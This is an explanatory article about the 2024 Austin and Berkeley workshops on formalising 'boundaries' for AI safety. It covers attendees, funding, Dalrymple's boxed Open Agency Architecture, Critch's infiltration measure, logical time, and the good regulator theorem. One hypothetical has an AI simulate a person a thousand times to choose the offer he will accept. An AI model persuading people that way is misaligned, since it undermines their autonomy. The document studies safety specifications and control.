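In his Manifund application, Lakin promised to return the money if the workshop produced no interesting projects to fund. He probably didn't return it. Manifund lists the project as complete, with $40,000 raised. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, the entry for this grant is a single sentence reporting that the workshop was a success and linking to a write-up. Entries for two other grants in the post mention that the recipients returned the money, so Alexander would probably have mentioned a refund here too.

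Lakin most likely used the seed fund for the April workshop. He wrote in December that he might spend seed money on further workshops, and by January a second workshop was his priority. But no public accounts confirm that he spent it this way, and no project has publicly credited the fund with paying a cook. Even if all $40,000 went to the Berkeley workshop, it would have covered only about half of the $75,000 he expected to need. Lakin's newsletter and funding pages don't identify who paid the rest.

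### Who came to Austin

All eight people whom Lakin had announced in November attended the February workshop, and five others joined them: Jeff Beck, Baltieri, Abram Demski, Adam Goldstein and Lisa Thiergart. Lakin's list of the thirteen gives only names, but their other work makes it possible to sort most of them:

- Alignment theory: Critch, Garrabrant, Demski, Dalrymple and Lakin. Garrabrant and Demski had written together on embedded agency, and all five had published on boundaries or on closely related ideas.
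- Active inference: Beck and Baltieri.
- Institutions and funding: Duettmann, whose institute was one of the backers, and Miyazono, who had just founded Atlas Computing.
- Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained AI models: Thiergart. According to Zhang and colleagues, she and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund to turn their research on steering language models into academic papers.
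- Hard to place from the attendance list alone: Tushant Jha (usually known as TJ), Alex Zhu and Goldstein.

Dalrymple also directed a large research budget. He runs the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, and by April the programme was accepting applications for the first phase of more than $74 million in funding over four years. Nothing published suggests that ARIA paid for either workshop, but participants could see it as a possible source of money for developing their ideas about boundaries.

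The active inference researchers were among the later additions. When Lakin asked for people with that background in November, none of the eight confirmed participants came from the field. There is no record of whether Beck and Baltieri applied or were invited. The Austin workshop had two active inference researchers and at least five alignment theorists, so it was mainly an alignment meeting with some outside expertise.

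Nobody labelled the thirteen attendees as chefs or cooks. Lakin had written in December that he had many good applications from potential cooks and more interested people than places. If his January remark about funding covered everyone who came, the people he had proposed to pay either didn't attend or didn't need the money.

### Who came to Berkeley

The Mathematical Boundaries Workshop had a different set of attendees. Unlike the February workshop, it has no published attendance list, so the names here come from organisers' and participants' accounts. Besides the three organisers, the people named are Nathaniel Virgo and Martin Biehl, who both gave talks, and Brendan Fong, who helped Baltieri lead the discussions. Virgo and Biehl work on artificial life, which studies the general properties of living systems by building and modelling artificial ones. Fong is a co-founder of the Topos Institute,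 a Berkeley non-profit for applied category theory.

Fong's colleague Sophie Libkind also attended, "with many fellow Topos researchers", and wrote about the workshop in Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024). Libkind gives only the first names of two other participants, Kevin and David. David may be David Jaz Myers, whose theory of systems Libkind recommends, or the Topos co-founder David Spivak, since Libkind also associates David with polynomial functors, a speciality of Spivak's. This evidence doesn't confirm that either man attended. The institute's researchers had relevant skills and many of them lived nearby, which explains the large Topos contingent.

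Miyazono estimated which conferences the participants would be most likely to attend. He put about 40% in applied category theory, 40% in artificial life, and 20% in cross-disciplinary events outside ordinary academia, like the workshop itself. He was trying to find a conference where most of the group could meet again, and the split made this difficult. He didn't publish the number of participants behind these rough percentages.

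Active inference is missing from this breakdown, even though it has its own annual international workshop. Alignment theory is missing too, but alignment researchers hold few academic conferences, and some of them are probably in the last 20%. The only people known to have attended both meetings are Lakin, Miyazono and Baltieri, who were all organisers of the April one. Miyazono said the overlap was lower than intended because many people weren't available. No account places Critch, Garrabrant or Demski in Berkeley, but there is no full list of attendees, so they could have come for part of the meeting, perhaps as guests Lakin invited for the final morning.

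Dalrymple had asked for the workshop, and the organisers hoped he would help run it, but he couldn't come. Miyazono did much of the moderating instead. He admitted afterwards that he didn't know enough mathematics for the job, and thanked Baltieri and Fong for taking over. Dalrymple's absence also meant that the group had to choose between mathematical definitions without the person who had the clearest plan for using one. Miyazono could explain what Atlas Computing wanted, but nobody there could decide for Dalrymple whether a definition suited his architecture.

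The low overlap was also partly deliberate. The organisers wanted the second meeting to produce mathematical models, so they invited more people with strong mathematical backgrounds who tended to favour formal definitions. The first workshop had an open call for applications, while the second seems to have relied mostly on invitations.

Even the length of the April meeting is unclear. Lakin's January plan and his newsletter both list five days. Miyazono's later account covers four, from Thursday to Sunday, when some participants were already leaving and visitors were arriving. Miyazono's account is probably right about the working sessions, since it goes through them day by day, and a Wednesday arrival day would explain the difference. Libkind's post, dated Thursday 25 April, describes the workshop in the past tense, so it must have ended by Sunday 21 April.

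### Who counts as an active inference researcher?

Baltieri is an expert on active inference. With Christopher Buckley, he derived PID control, a standard method of feedback control in engineering, as a special case of it. Before the Austin meeting, he had also published *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* with co-authors, which raises a serious objection to the way the theory's supporters use Markov blankets.

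Biehl has a similar record. In 2018 he and several colleagues extended active inference to agents with other built-in motivations. In 2021 he, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai published a technical critique of the free-energy principle, which showed that several published definitions of a Markov blanket aren't equivalent and gave counterexamples to a central step in Friston's original argument. Virgo and Biehl have also worked together on when one can interpret a physical system as reasoning about its surroundings. This is close to Friston's question, but their answer doesn't depend on the free-energy principle.

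Beck is a computational neuroscientist whose best-known early work concerns how populations of neurons represent probabilities. Much of the case for calling him an active inference researcher comes from his later work, including a method for detecting Markov blankets in data.

If "active inference researcher" means anyone who has published on active inference or develops its methods, then Beck, Baltieri and Biehl all qualify, and both workshops included at least one. If it means someone who defends the free-energy principle as a theory of living things, Beck is the only plausible candidate among the named participants, and he is documented only in Austin. The broader meaning is more useful because the alignment theorists needed people who understood the mathematics of Markov blankets, whether or not they accepted Friston's larger claims. Critics may even have been better guests, since Baltieri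 and Biehl already knew where the existing definitions failed. The drawback is that Critch had objections to active inference, and neither meeting is known to have included Friston or any of his close collaborators to answer them.

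## What questions did the February 2024 workshop in Austin take up?

In the call for applications, Lakin listed five questions for the workshop:

- How can boundaries help with safety?
- What, formally, is a "boundary protocol", a set of conditions for exceptions to the default ban on violating boundaries?
- Critch's definition depends on physical time. How could it use logical time instead?
- Which fields already have theories, or working implementations, of this kind of boundary?
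- Which empirical projects could people start as soon as possible, to test and apply boundary-based approaches to safety?

He wanted the meeting to identify promising research directions and projects, such as working out what a formal language for boundary-based ethics would need.

The documents from before the workshop show what the sessions were meant to cover, but not what Beck and Baltieri contributed or what the group agreed on. For an account of the discussions, Lakin referred readers of his newsletter to a personal retrospective by Miyazono. Miyazono later wrote that the workshop was meant to develop a sense of what one might want to do with boundaries. He also wrote that one lesson from it was to set aside a big block of time for writing, so the participants probably talked a lot and wrote little.

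The most useful of the earlier documents is *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue that Lakin and Dalrymple published on 6 February, four days before the workshop began. Lakin suspected that Dalrymple, Critch and Garrabrant wanted different things from the same concept, and Dalrymple thought this was roughly right.

### What Dalrymple wanted

Dalrymple ultimately wanted to formalise injunctions against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He borrowed this division from the philosopher Garrett Cullity's *Concern, Respect, & Cooperation*. He had in mind mainly the boundaries around humans, and to some degree those around animals, plants and perhaps institutions.

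Lakin could see how boundaries might help prevent harm and protect autonomy, but not what they had to do with cooperation. Dalrymple suggested using boundaries to identify the humans in a model of the world, and then defining a cooperative game with those humans as players. Otherwise, an AI system that can predict someone's brain in detail might leave that person out of the game and treat them as part of the environment, like a non-player character in a video game. If having a boundary is what makes someone a player, they remain one however predictable they are. Dalrymple said he hadn't thought much about this direction.

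Lakin replied that he had had similar thoughts, but his version seems to conflict with Dalrymple's. In Lakin's view, an agent is sovereign for an observer only to the extent that the observer can't tell what is going on inside it. The concept of a person's boundary would then no longer apply for anyone who could simulate that person from a detailed brain scan, and Dalrymple needs the boundary to hold in exactly that situation.

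Critch's measure gives each of them some support. Scanning a brain counts as exfiltration, since information leaves the inside without passing through the person's actions. But an AI system could learn to predict the person just as well from years of their emails, and then exfiltration would be zero and the boundary perfect. The measure is good enough for deciding who counts as a player, but it doesn't protect anyone from an accurate predictor.

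### The role of boundaries in the Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple wanted these injunctions for his Open Agency Architecture. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme formerly went by that name, according to Miyazono's *Announcing Atlas Computing* (2024). According to passages Lakin collected in the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, the architecture keeps highly capable AI systems in a box, and people take out only plans that solve a bounded task over a limited period and verifiably satisfy safety criteria. One criterion is that the plan doesn't violate the natural boundaries of humans. The AI systems never have to value humans for their own sake.

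This depends on what Dalrymple calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions). It says that there is some set of features of possible futures, which humans can understand, with two properties:

- If all the features are near zero, humanity is very probably safe from existential catastrophe.
- Keeping them all at zero is feasible, with high probability, using technology within scientific reach.

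Boundary violations are Dalrymple's main candidate for these features. Most of the specifications would be prohibitions, because the aim is to avoid catastrophe, not to satisfy every human value. A few would describe what people want the system to accomplish. Language models would help people write both kinds in the world model's formal language.

Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin's 2023 explanation of the plan, also in the compilation, illustrates the plan's limited scope. Dalrymple's architecture could work to prevent deaths from violence or pandemics, but probably not deaths from cancer. Cancer takes place inside the person's Markov blanket, so intervening would conflict with preserving the boundary.

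In the dialogue, Dalrymple describes two ways to put boundaries into the world model. One is to build them into the basic vocabulary the system uses to describe anything, which would make it more likely to recognise beings who matter morally. The other is to have people help construct a model in neutral causal terms and add boundaries afterwards as a layer of interpretation. He mainly planned to involve people in constructing the model, and thought adding boundaries afterwards might be just as easy. He considered thinking through both routes to be at the frontier of conceptual research on boundaries, so it was a natural topic for Austin.

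Building boundaries into a model could also make it simpler. Dalrymple's example is a fluid, which one can model as cells with a net flow across each wall, without tracking every molecule. A cell of water has a boundary in this sense, but nobody needs to protect it. A model that describes everything in terms of boundaries would therefore contain a huge number of them, and someone would still have to mark the few that belong to people.

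### The surgeon and boundary protocols

Lakin's impression was that Critch wanted to find the right boundary protocol, on the theory that all cooperation with other agents will be safe if everyone follows it. Lakin hadn't yet spoken to Critch and was recalling something Dalrymple had told him. Critch's published plans for the concept were broader than Dalrymple's. He was applying it to AI containment, corrigibility (roughly, whether an AI system accepts correction), limiting side effects and counterfactuals in decision theory. He also believed that some abstract principles for respecting boundaries are simple enough to transfer across species and scales of organisation.

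Dalrymple thought that Critch's full vision, if it worked out, would be "strictly superior" to his own. He couldn't see how to fill in the mathematics, and wanted to find out whether Critch, perhaps with help from other participants, could sketch a way to do it.

Dalrymple's example was the surgeon, whose blade counts as infiltration by Critch's measure even though the patient has consented. Without boundary protocols, he said, the patient could not stop an overzealous protector of boundaries from blocking the operation. The rule would then take away the patient's control over their own body, although he wanted it partly as a way to respect autonomy. The same problem arises in the cancer case, where a workable protocol for consent would at least mean that the architecture did not have to obstruct treatment.

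Neither the call nor the dialogue contains a formal protocol, but a simple one might allow the surgeon to operate if the patient has communicated consent, the consent covers this operation, and the patient hasn't withdrawn it. An anaesthetised patient can't withdraw consent, so the protocol would have to specify whether earlier consent still applies if the surgeon finds a second tumour during the operation. The simple version would also forbid surgery on someone who arrives unconscious after a car crash and never consented, even if they would die without it.

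The protocol also has to exclude consent obtained by drugging or threatening the patient. One could require that nobody improperly crossed the patient's boundary beforehand to get the consent. This makes the definition refer to itself, but harmlessly, because each check looks only at earlier events. Deception is a bigger problem, because a surgeon's lie about the risks reaches the patient through hearing, a normal channel, and a test for boundary violations would not detect it.

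Critch's account of consent in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* covers only part of this. In his example, the decision rule of a paramecium named Bailey directly causes it to open up at the moment the DNA comes in. A surgical patient, by contrast, decides hours earlier and does nothing under anaesthetic while someone else cuts. A protocol for surgery therefore has to connect a boundary crossing to an earlier decision and specify how long that decision lasts.

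Computer security is much closer to having a finished protocol. In the object-capability model, which Mark Miller of the Foresight Institute has worked on, a program can use a resource only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it, and it can pass that reference to another program. Consent to surgery closely resembles handing over a reference that allows one operation and then expires. The analogy helps with questions about the scope and withdrawal of consent, but less with deception, because a program tricked into passing on a reference has still passed it on. Software also has an operating system or cryptography to block everyone without the reference, and human skin has no equivalent.

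### Physical time and logical time

Garrabrant's interests were further from Dalrymple's. Lakin, who had talked to him, reports that he was thinking about boundaries in the world generally, as ways to preserve causal locality, predictability and evolution. Causal locality means that things mostly affect what is near them, which lets people understand or change one part of the world without dealing with all of it. Studying boundaries in this general sense is quite different from asking which boundaries around agents an AI system should respect.

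According to Dalrymple, Garrabrant also wanted to define boundaries without assuming time. Critch's definition uses a single clock for the whole world, which Dalrymple called "clearly inadequate". Dalrymple preferred a partial order, which places one event before another only if the first causally precedes the second. He thought Garrabrant's approach was better still but would make boundaries even harder to define.

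An example shows how the three approaches differ. An AI system sends Ben an offer to buy his house. The offer appears on his screen, the light reaches his eyes, and he decides to accept. Meanwhile, his sister, in another city, seals a letter advising him not to sell. The letter arrives the next day.

A global clock assigns each of these events to a tick. The same tick length has to suit the AI system's processor, Ben's brain and the postal service. If it is too long for Ben's brain, the offer will look as if it bypassed his eyes. Using a global clock also means specifying whether the sister sealed the envelope before or after Ben read the offer, although the order makes no difference.

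With a partial order, the screen comes before the eyes and the eyes before the decision, however long each stage takes. Sealing the letter comes before its arrival and has no order relative to Ben's reading. One could then rewrite Critch's infiltration for a single event $v$ inside an agent as

$$\mathrm{Mut}\big(v;\,E_{\prec v}\mid V_{\prec v},A_{\prec v},P_{\prec v}\big),$$

where $E_{\prec v}$ stands for all the events in the environment that come causally before $v$, and the other terms do the same for the inside and the two parts of the boundary. If everything from the screen reaches Ben's decision through his eyes, this is zero. No tick appears in the formula, although the list of events still has to be detailed enough to include what happens in his eyes.

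Logical time makes a difference if the AI system can simulate Ben. Suppose it tries a thousand draft offers on the simulation and sends the one that the simulated Ben accepts. The simulation comes before Ben's decision in physical time, and also in a partial order of physical events. Logical time, as people in agent foundations usually use the term, instead orders facts by which ones have to be worked out first. One such fact is how Ben's way of making decisions would respond to this offer. The AI system's choice of offer and Ben's acceptance both depend on that fact, so it comes before both in logical time.

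Under a definition based on logical time, the offer could therefore count as depending on Ben's inside, even though every physical signal went through his eyes. That wouldn't show that the AI system did anything wrong, since Ben's sister also chose her arguments by imagining how he would react. If Ben is trying to predict the AI system while it predicts him, neither of them clearly comes first in logical time.

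Garrabrant's view of time draws on Pearl's work and on logical induction, a method Garrabrant helped develop for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time* quotes Garrabrant's claim that the Pearlian theory is the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein. The paper tries to spell out the theory's connection to time, which Pearl's book on causality leaves implicit.

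One can sometimes infer the direction of a dependence from statistics alone. Suppose a lamp is on only when two switches are both on, and people set the switches independently. A table of how often each combination occurs will show that the switches are unrelated overall. When the lamp is off, however, they are related, because if one is on, the other must be off. Under Pearl's usual assumptions, this pattern implies that the lamp depends on the switches and not the other way round, so one can infer that the switches come before the lamp even though the table records no times.

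Dalrymple said a partial order might be adequate for his purposes, but he wouldn't be shocked if Garrabrant's version turned out to be "crucially necessary". The partial order is probably adequate for violence and pandemics, because those harms involve physical events that bypass normal channels. Logical time is more likely to be needed for persuasion by a system that can simulate its target, and Dalrymple already regarded psychological harm as a weak point of the concept.

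### Boundaries that people have to choose

Miyazono raised a different problem in a comment under the dialogue. Lakin had suggested, and Dalrymple had agreed, that Markov blankets are a natural abstraction for locating the important boundaries. A natural abstraction is a concept that very different observers would arrive at because of how the world is structured. Miyazono thought this might be true where people expect a single intuitive boundary, as with a human body, but that in other cases someone has to choose among several possible boundaries. His examples were property rights and the sovereignty of communities or municipalities, which depend on culture, local law and custom, and "vary wildly".

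Even bodies lead to such choices. Miyazono asked the questions mentioned earlier about fetuses, euthanasia and ethanol, and also whether the carbon dioxide in his breath counts as a toxin that he is feeding to other people. He couldn't come up with a single compelling rule for how much of a substance is too much, though he allowed that this might reflect more on him than on the problem.

Miyazono saw advantages in accepting that people choose some boundaries. Developers could build systems that match the boundaries the law already protects, instead of enforcing only objectively derived ones. This would make an open agency architecture easier to deploy. He thought the participants might well have considered the subject out of scope, and he guessed that objectively derived boundaries may be enough for preserving life.

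For a formal specification, this would mean separating the rule from the list of boundaries it applies to. The rule might be that a plan crosses no boundary on the list without permission, and each jurisdiction would supply its own list. If a country's law didn't protect some group of people, its list would leave them out, and a plan could be proved to obey the rule without protecting them.

Chosen boundaries also make the feasibility half of Dalrymple's hypothesis harder to satisfy. If two countries claim the same island and both claims are on the list, nobody can land there without violating one of them. If any amount of carbon dioxide counts as poison, nobody can exhale near another person without committing a violation. Avoiding all violations is possible only if someone has already settled the conflicting claims and set a threshold for each substance. These are legal and political decisions,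 though Critch had hoped that boundaries would be easier to agree on than preferences.

The Foresight Institute's 2023 working group had considered intellectual, psychological, emotional and cultural boundaries as well as physical and cellular ones. Most of those would probably need the same kind of decision, so it seems less likely that researchers could find the less physical boundaries by measurement alone.

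### Fields to borrow from and projects to start

In his call, Lakin had already partly answered the question of which fields have theories of boundaries. He listed active inference, Cartesian frames, computer security, research on gap junctions between cells, and the biologist Michael Levin's work on how cells cooperate. These fields cover different questions. Active inference offers a way to locate a boundary, and computer security has rules for who may cross one.

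Cells that exchange signals through gap junctions can act together as a tissue, so openings in the cells' boundaries help create a larger agent with its own boundary. Sealing every cell would kill the body, and any formal definition that applies at several scales has to allow for these openings. The alignment theorists needed to know this, and biologists could have told them.

The workshop made less progress on the question about empirical projects. In the first version of the call, Lakin asked for guests who were "willing and able to implement approaches planned at the workshop", such as PhD candidates or postdocs looking for a new project. He warned that the worst outcome would be "a bunch of promised follow-ups that result in nothing". He later dropped both the requirement and the warning, and asked only for experience with relevant frameworks.

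Wentworth, who wasn't at the workshop, had published a list of open problems that included how modular trained neural networks are, and whether boundaries appear in complex systems by default or only under pressure from training or selection. Researchers could study the first problem on existing models without waiting for a final definition of a boundary.

The seed fund is the best evidence of what happened to the plan for projects. On 6 February, the day the dialogue came out, Lakin asked Scott Alexander whether he could spend the $40,000 on a second workshop if he didn't use it for projects from the first. Alexander agreed two days later. On 28 February, after the Austin meeting, *Atlas Computing updates* (Miyazono, 2024) still described the money as being for regranting.

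Lakin confirmed in his final report on Manifund that most of the fund went to the April workshop and the rest to three small grants. Thomas Cederborg, who wasn't at the Austin meeting, received $3,000 in June for work on roughly "acausal definitions of autonomy and boundaries", which sounds close to Garrabrant's interest in definitions that don't rely on physical causation. Baltieri received $3,000 in July to travel from Japan to ILIAD, an alignment conference. Tushant Jha received $4,100 in September for a project that Lakin wasn't sure he could name. The grants totaled $10,100, leaving about $30,000 for the April workshop. Jha's project might have been empirical, but the other two grants paid for theory and travel.

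## What mathematics did the April 2024 workshop in Berkeley work on?

The organisers wanted the April group to make mathematical design decisions and produce a model definite enough to be useful. Miyazono later said the natural next question is what the model would be useful for.

The plan for each day was a talk and a small-group session before lunch, then another session and a longer discussion in the afternoon. The workshop followed this plan until Thursday morning, when the participants wanted to keep discussing Martin Biehl's opening talk, so the small groups met after lunch instead. Miyazono calls the talk interesting but doesn't mention its subject.

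### Wholes, parts and gliders

One group tried to specify things by the wholes they take part in, whereas scientists usually describe the parts and how they fit together, then derive the whole. A chess pawn, for example, is a pawn because of its role in the game, so a bottle cap can serve as one if the players move it by the rules for pawns. Miyazono calls the formalism the group was looking for "cocategorical". Category theory mostly describes how to build things up by composition, and the prefix "co-" marks a version with the arrows reversed.

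This approach could help decide what belongs inside a boundary. A pacemaker and a bullet may both be in someone's chest, but only the pacemaker helps circulate their blood. A safety rule should probably protect the pacemaker and let a surgeon remove the bullet. The method requires knowing the whole first, so it would help an AI system that already has a model of the human body more than one searching for unknown agents.

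The other group worked on gliders in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. It poses the same problem as the grasshopper, because it consists of different cells as it moves and soon leaves any small region drawn around it.

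The group wanted to keep track of gliders as nondeterministic, or "possibilistic", closed dynamical systems. A dynamical system is a set of states with a rule for getting from each state to the next, and it is closed if the rule doesn't depend on anything outside it. A glider alone on an empty grid fits this definition, but on a crowded grid other patterns can run into it. The sixteen cells around the three-by-three square it occupies have 65,536 combinations of live and dead, and many of them would wreck it. The possibilistic approach leaves out the surroundings, rather than treating all these combinations as inputs, and records only what might happen next. The simplest version has five states, the glider's four shapes and "wrecked", and each shape can lead to the next shape or to "wrecked".

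A possibilistic description treats a one-in-a-billion collision the same as a common one. This avoids a weakness of Critch's measure, under which an influence that almost never varies counts as almost no infiltration. It is attractive for preventing catastrophes, but almost anything could happen to a person, so every plan would count as possibly fatal unless someone first decided which possibilities to ignore.

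### The good regulator theorem

On Friday morning Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on control theory, particularly the good regulator theorem. According to Miyazono, the participants found it so engaging that they agreed to spend the rest of the workshop on related ideas.

The theorem comes from cybernetics, a field that the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948 and defined as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* describes today's research on complex systems as a revival and extension of cybernetics. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady, or within limits, despite disturbances. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) give the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light vary, and the hunter's brain has to compensate so that the shot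 hits.

Engineers who design a regulator often start by building a model of the system. Conant and Ashby thought people had treated this as only one possible method, and they wanted to show that it is necessary. If it is, a brain that successfully regulates its owner's survival must model its environment, and neurophysiologists can look for that model.

In their setup, the system produces an event $s$, the regulator produces a response $r$, and the two together determine an outcome $z$. Regulation is as successful as possible when the entropy of the outcomes,

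$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z),$$

is as small as possible. If the outcome is always the same, the entropy is zero.

Suppose that the weather would leave a greenhouse a whole number of degrees, from 0 to 7, above its target temperature, each with equal probability, and that a cooler can stay off or remove 4 degrees. With the cooler always off, there are eight equally likely outcomes, and the entropy is 3 bits. The best policy is to turn the cooler on only when the greenhouse would otherwise be at least 4 degrees too warm. The greenhouse then ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too warm, and the entropy is 2 bits.

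Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator gives exactly one response to each event in the system. If a regulator responds to the same event in different ways that lead to different outcomes, it isn't optimal, because moving some probability from the less common outcome to the more common one would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to an event only if all the responses lead to the same outcome, and then it can drop all but one of them without doing any worse. Its responses are now a function of the system's events, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

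The title of their paper is a stronger claim than this. If the greenhouse had a second, identical cooler and a coin toss decided which one ran on hot days, the temperature would be as steady as before, but the response would no longer be a function of the weather. This regulator would be optimal without being a model. Conant and Ashby admit that such regulators exist and call them unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that the theorem doesn't strictly establish the claim in the title, even in its own terms.

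The standard complaint is that "model" means very little here. The greenhouse's model sorts eight kinds of weather into only two groups. If the walls were so well insulated that no weather affected the temperature, the best regulator could leave the cooler off forever, and it would still count as a model because a constant function is a function. It wouldn't need to predict or remember anything. The authors call the result an isomorphism in their abstract, which normally means an exact correspondence of structure, but a function can map any number of events to the same output. They were partly aware of the problem. They noted that isomorphism has so many definitions that one could seemingly make any such claim true by adjusting them, but they thought their own case natural enough to be worth stating.

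Calling the regulator "good" is also questionable. A failed cooling system that holds a greenhouse at a steady 60 degrees counts as a perfect regulator because the temperature has zero entropy, even though every plant is dead. A commenter on Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) thought the original paper "seems awful" because Conant and Ashby should have justified choices like this one.

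Researchers in agent foundations still thought the theorem worth repairing. Wentworth dropped the assumptions that the regulator is deterministic and observes the whole system, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for regulators with imperfect knowledge. A proof that capable agents must contain a model of the world would interest alignment researchers because it would apply to systems nobody has built yet. Artificial life researchers had reason to doubt that such a model is necessary, since they had built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model inside. The topic therefore suited a meeting of the two fields, although few alignment theorists seem to have heard the talk. Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and a fourth co-author later proved their own version, which uses a different notion of model.

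### The law of requisite variety

One of Friday's small groups tried to generalise Ashby's law of requisite variety, which limits how much any regulator can achieve with a given number of responses. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) presents the law as a game played on a table. One player picks a row (the disturbance), the regulator sees it and picks a column (the response), and the entry where they meet is the outcome. The law applies when no outcome appears twice in the same column, so two different disturbances met with the same response always lead to different outcomes.

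The greenhouse meets this condition. With the cooler off, eight kinds of weather lead to eight temperatures, and with it on, they lead to eight temperatures that are each 4 degrees lower. Any particular temperature can result from at most one kind of weather with the cooler off and one with it on. Two responses can therefore bring at most two of the eight disturbances to the same outcome, and at least $8/2=4$ outcomes must remain. Measured in bits, the law is

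$$V_{\text{outcomes}} \ge V_{\text{disturbances}} - V_{\text{responses}},$$

which here gives $3-1=2$. Holding the temperature constant would take at least eight responses.

This is only a lower bound, and a badly chosen response may not reach it. If the cooler removed 10 degrees instead of 4, no temperature in one column would appear in the other, and every policy would leave eight outcomes. Random responses also do worse than the bound. If the greenhouse's owner switches the original cooler on and off by tossing a coin, the temperature can end up anywhere from 4 degrees too cold to 7 degrees too warm, and the entropy rises to 3.5 bits, more than if the cooler had stayed off. Ashby also derives an entropy version of the law, in which the bound is lowest when the disturbance completely determines the response. Conant and Ashby's proof later relied on much the same point.

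The greenhouse's walls can do some of the regulating. Suppose better insulation makes the eight kinds of weather come in pairs with identical effects, so that the greenhouse would be 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees too warm with the cooler off. The same cooler can then reduce the outcomes to two, 0 and 2 degrees. Ashby covers this case by letting each outcome appear up to $k$ times in a column, which lowers the bound by $\log_2 k$, here 1 bit. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on cybernetics, calls this reduction "buffering".

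A membrane buffers an agent against disturbances, and the agent responds through its own actions. The better the membrane, the fewer responses the agent needs. But a completely sealed membrane would also keep out information the agent needs in order to respond. Ashby uses this to explain why higher organisms have sensitive skins and an instinct for curiosity, even though avoiding disturbances might seem safer. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. The cow's brain has a centre that produces more heat when the blood cools, but the skin detects the cold air first, so the blood temperature rises without falling first. Critch's definition allows for this kind of input, since influence that enters through the passive boundary isn't infiltration.

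The law's empirical content is less clear. Ashby himself wrote that it concerns possible arrangements in a table and does not depend on experiment. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called it a "limited tautology" and warned that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss good options. A roof, for instance, handles millions of patterns of rainfall with only one response. The extended law accommodates the roof by making $k$ enormous, but then the only way to find $k$ is to see how well the roof works.

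Counting responses is also difficult outside a table. Ashby concluded that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". This assumes the officials who carried out his orders were part of the system he was regulating. Counting them as part of the regulator gives a very different answer. Applying the law therefore requires first drawing a boundary around the regulator.

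### Physical boundaries and viability regimes

The law concerns only the number of outcomes, not whether the agent can survive them. Ashby adds survival by supposing that an organism has essential variables, such as body temperature, and can live at only a few of their values. If the plants in the original greenhouse survive only at 0 or 1 degree above the target, a cooler with two settings can't always save them, because at least four temperatures remain possible however its owner uses it. Four settings, removing 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees, would be enough.

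This range of survivable states is a boundary in a different sense from a cell's membrane. In his notes on the workshop, Miyazono suggested calling such boundaries "margins" or "viability regimes". He thought "membrane" might suit the physical kind, which separates an agent's body from its surroundings but needn't be made of matter. A viability regime separates the agent's happy states from its sad ones. A person standing in a snowstorm without a coat may have intact skin and still be close to leaving their viability regime.

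A definition from Virgo and colleagues gives this idea a precise form. It starts with a good set $G$, the states of the agent and its environment in which things are going well. Being in $G$ now isn't enough, since the next state might be outside it. The definition therefore looks for a smaller set $R$ that the combined system never leaves. If $h$ is the rule that takes each state to the next, the agent is a good regulator when there is some $R$ with

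$$R \ne \varnothing, \qquad h(R)\subseteq R \subseteq G.$$

The middle condition, $h(R)\subseteq R$, makes $R$ a forward-closed set, one of the concepts Libkind listed as necessary for making sense of Virgo's talk.

Their example of a good set is a room between 19 and 25 degrees. Suppose the room warms by 1 degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by 1 degree a minute when it is off. After each change, a thermostat reads the temperature and switches the heater on at 20 degrees or below and off at 24 or above. Counting only whole degrees, the good set has fourteen states, because the heater can be on or off at each of seven temperatures. Two of these states lead out of the set. At 25 degrees with the heater on, the room reaches 26 before the thermostat reacts, and at 19 with the heater off, it falls to 18. If the room starts in any of the other twelve states, the temperature always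 stays between 19 and 25.

A safety rule that protects viability regimes would cover some harms that physical boundaries miss. Destroying all of someone's food or blocking out the sun needn't pierce anyone's skin, but both take people out of the set of states in which they can keep themselves alive. The rule would also count the harm before anyone dies, just as the heater left on at 25 degrees is a problem while the room is still comfortable. It would handle surgery better too, because a successful operation cuts the patient's skin but leaves them in a state from which they can survive for longer.

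The same rule would permit other harms. A prisoner whose guards provide food, warmth and medical care may stay alive as reliably as anyone. The definition only requires the state to remain in the good set, so it doesn't penalise their imprisonment. Someone could add freedom of movement to the good set, then privacy, property and so on, but the list would gradually become a description of what people want, which proponents of boundaries had hoped to avoid needing. It therefore seems better to keep both concepts, using physical boundaries to protect control over one's body and viability regimes to protect the supply of things one needs. Dalrymple's proposal to add a few positive goals to a list of prohibitions already has roughly this form.

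Regulation also doesn't help much in finding agents. Virgo and colleagues write that an observer imposes the good set on the system and chooses the boundary between the agent and its environment. Apart from a technical modelling choice, their definition treats the two sides alike, so one could equally say that the room regulates the thermostat. They suggest that numerical measures might show some of the observer's choices to be better than others. An idea from the workshop that Miyazono liked could provide such a measure. It treats an agent as something whose description keeps getting longer as one considers more of the universe, unless one ascribes a purpose to it. For example, predicting a thermostat's switches for every possible sequence of weather would take a long list, while "it keeps the room near 22 degrees" is short and nearly as accurate. Comparing descriptions this way would also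 identify the thermostat as the regulator, because ascribing a goal to the room wouldn't shorten its description.

### Why the conversation was "fraught and halting"

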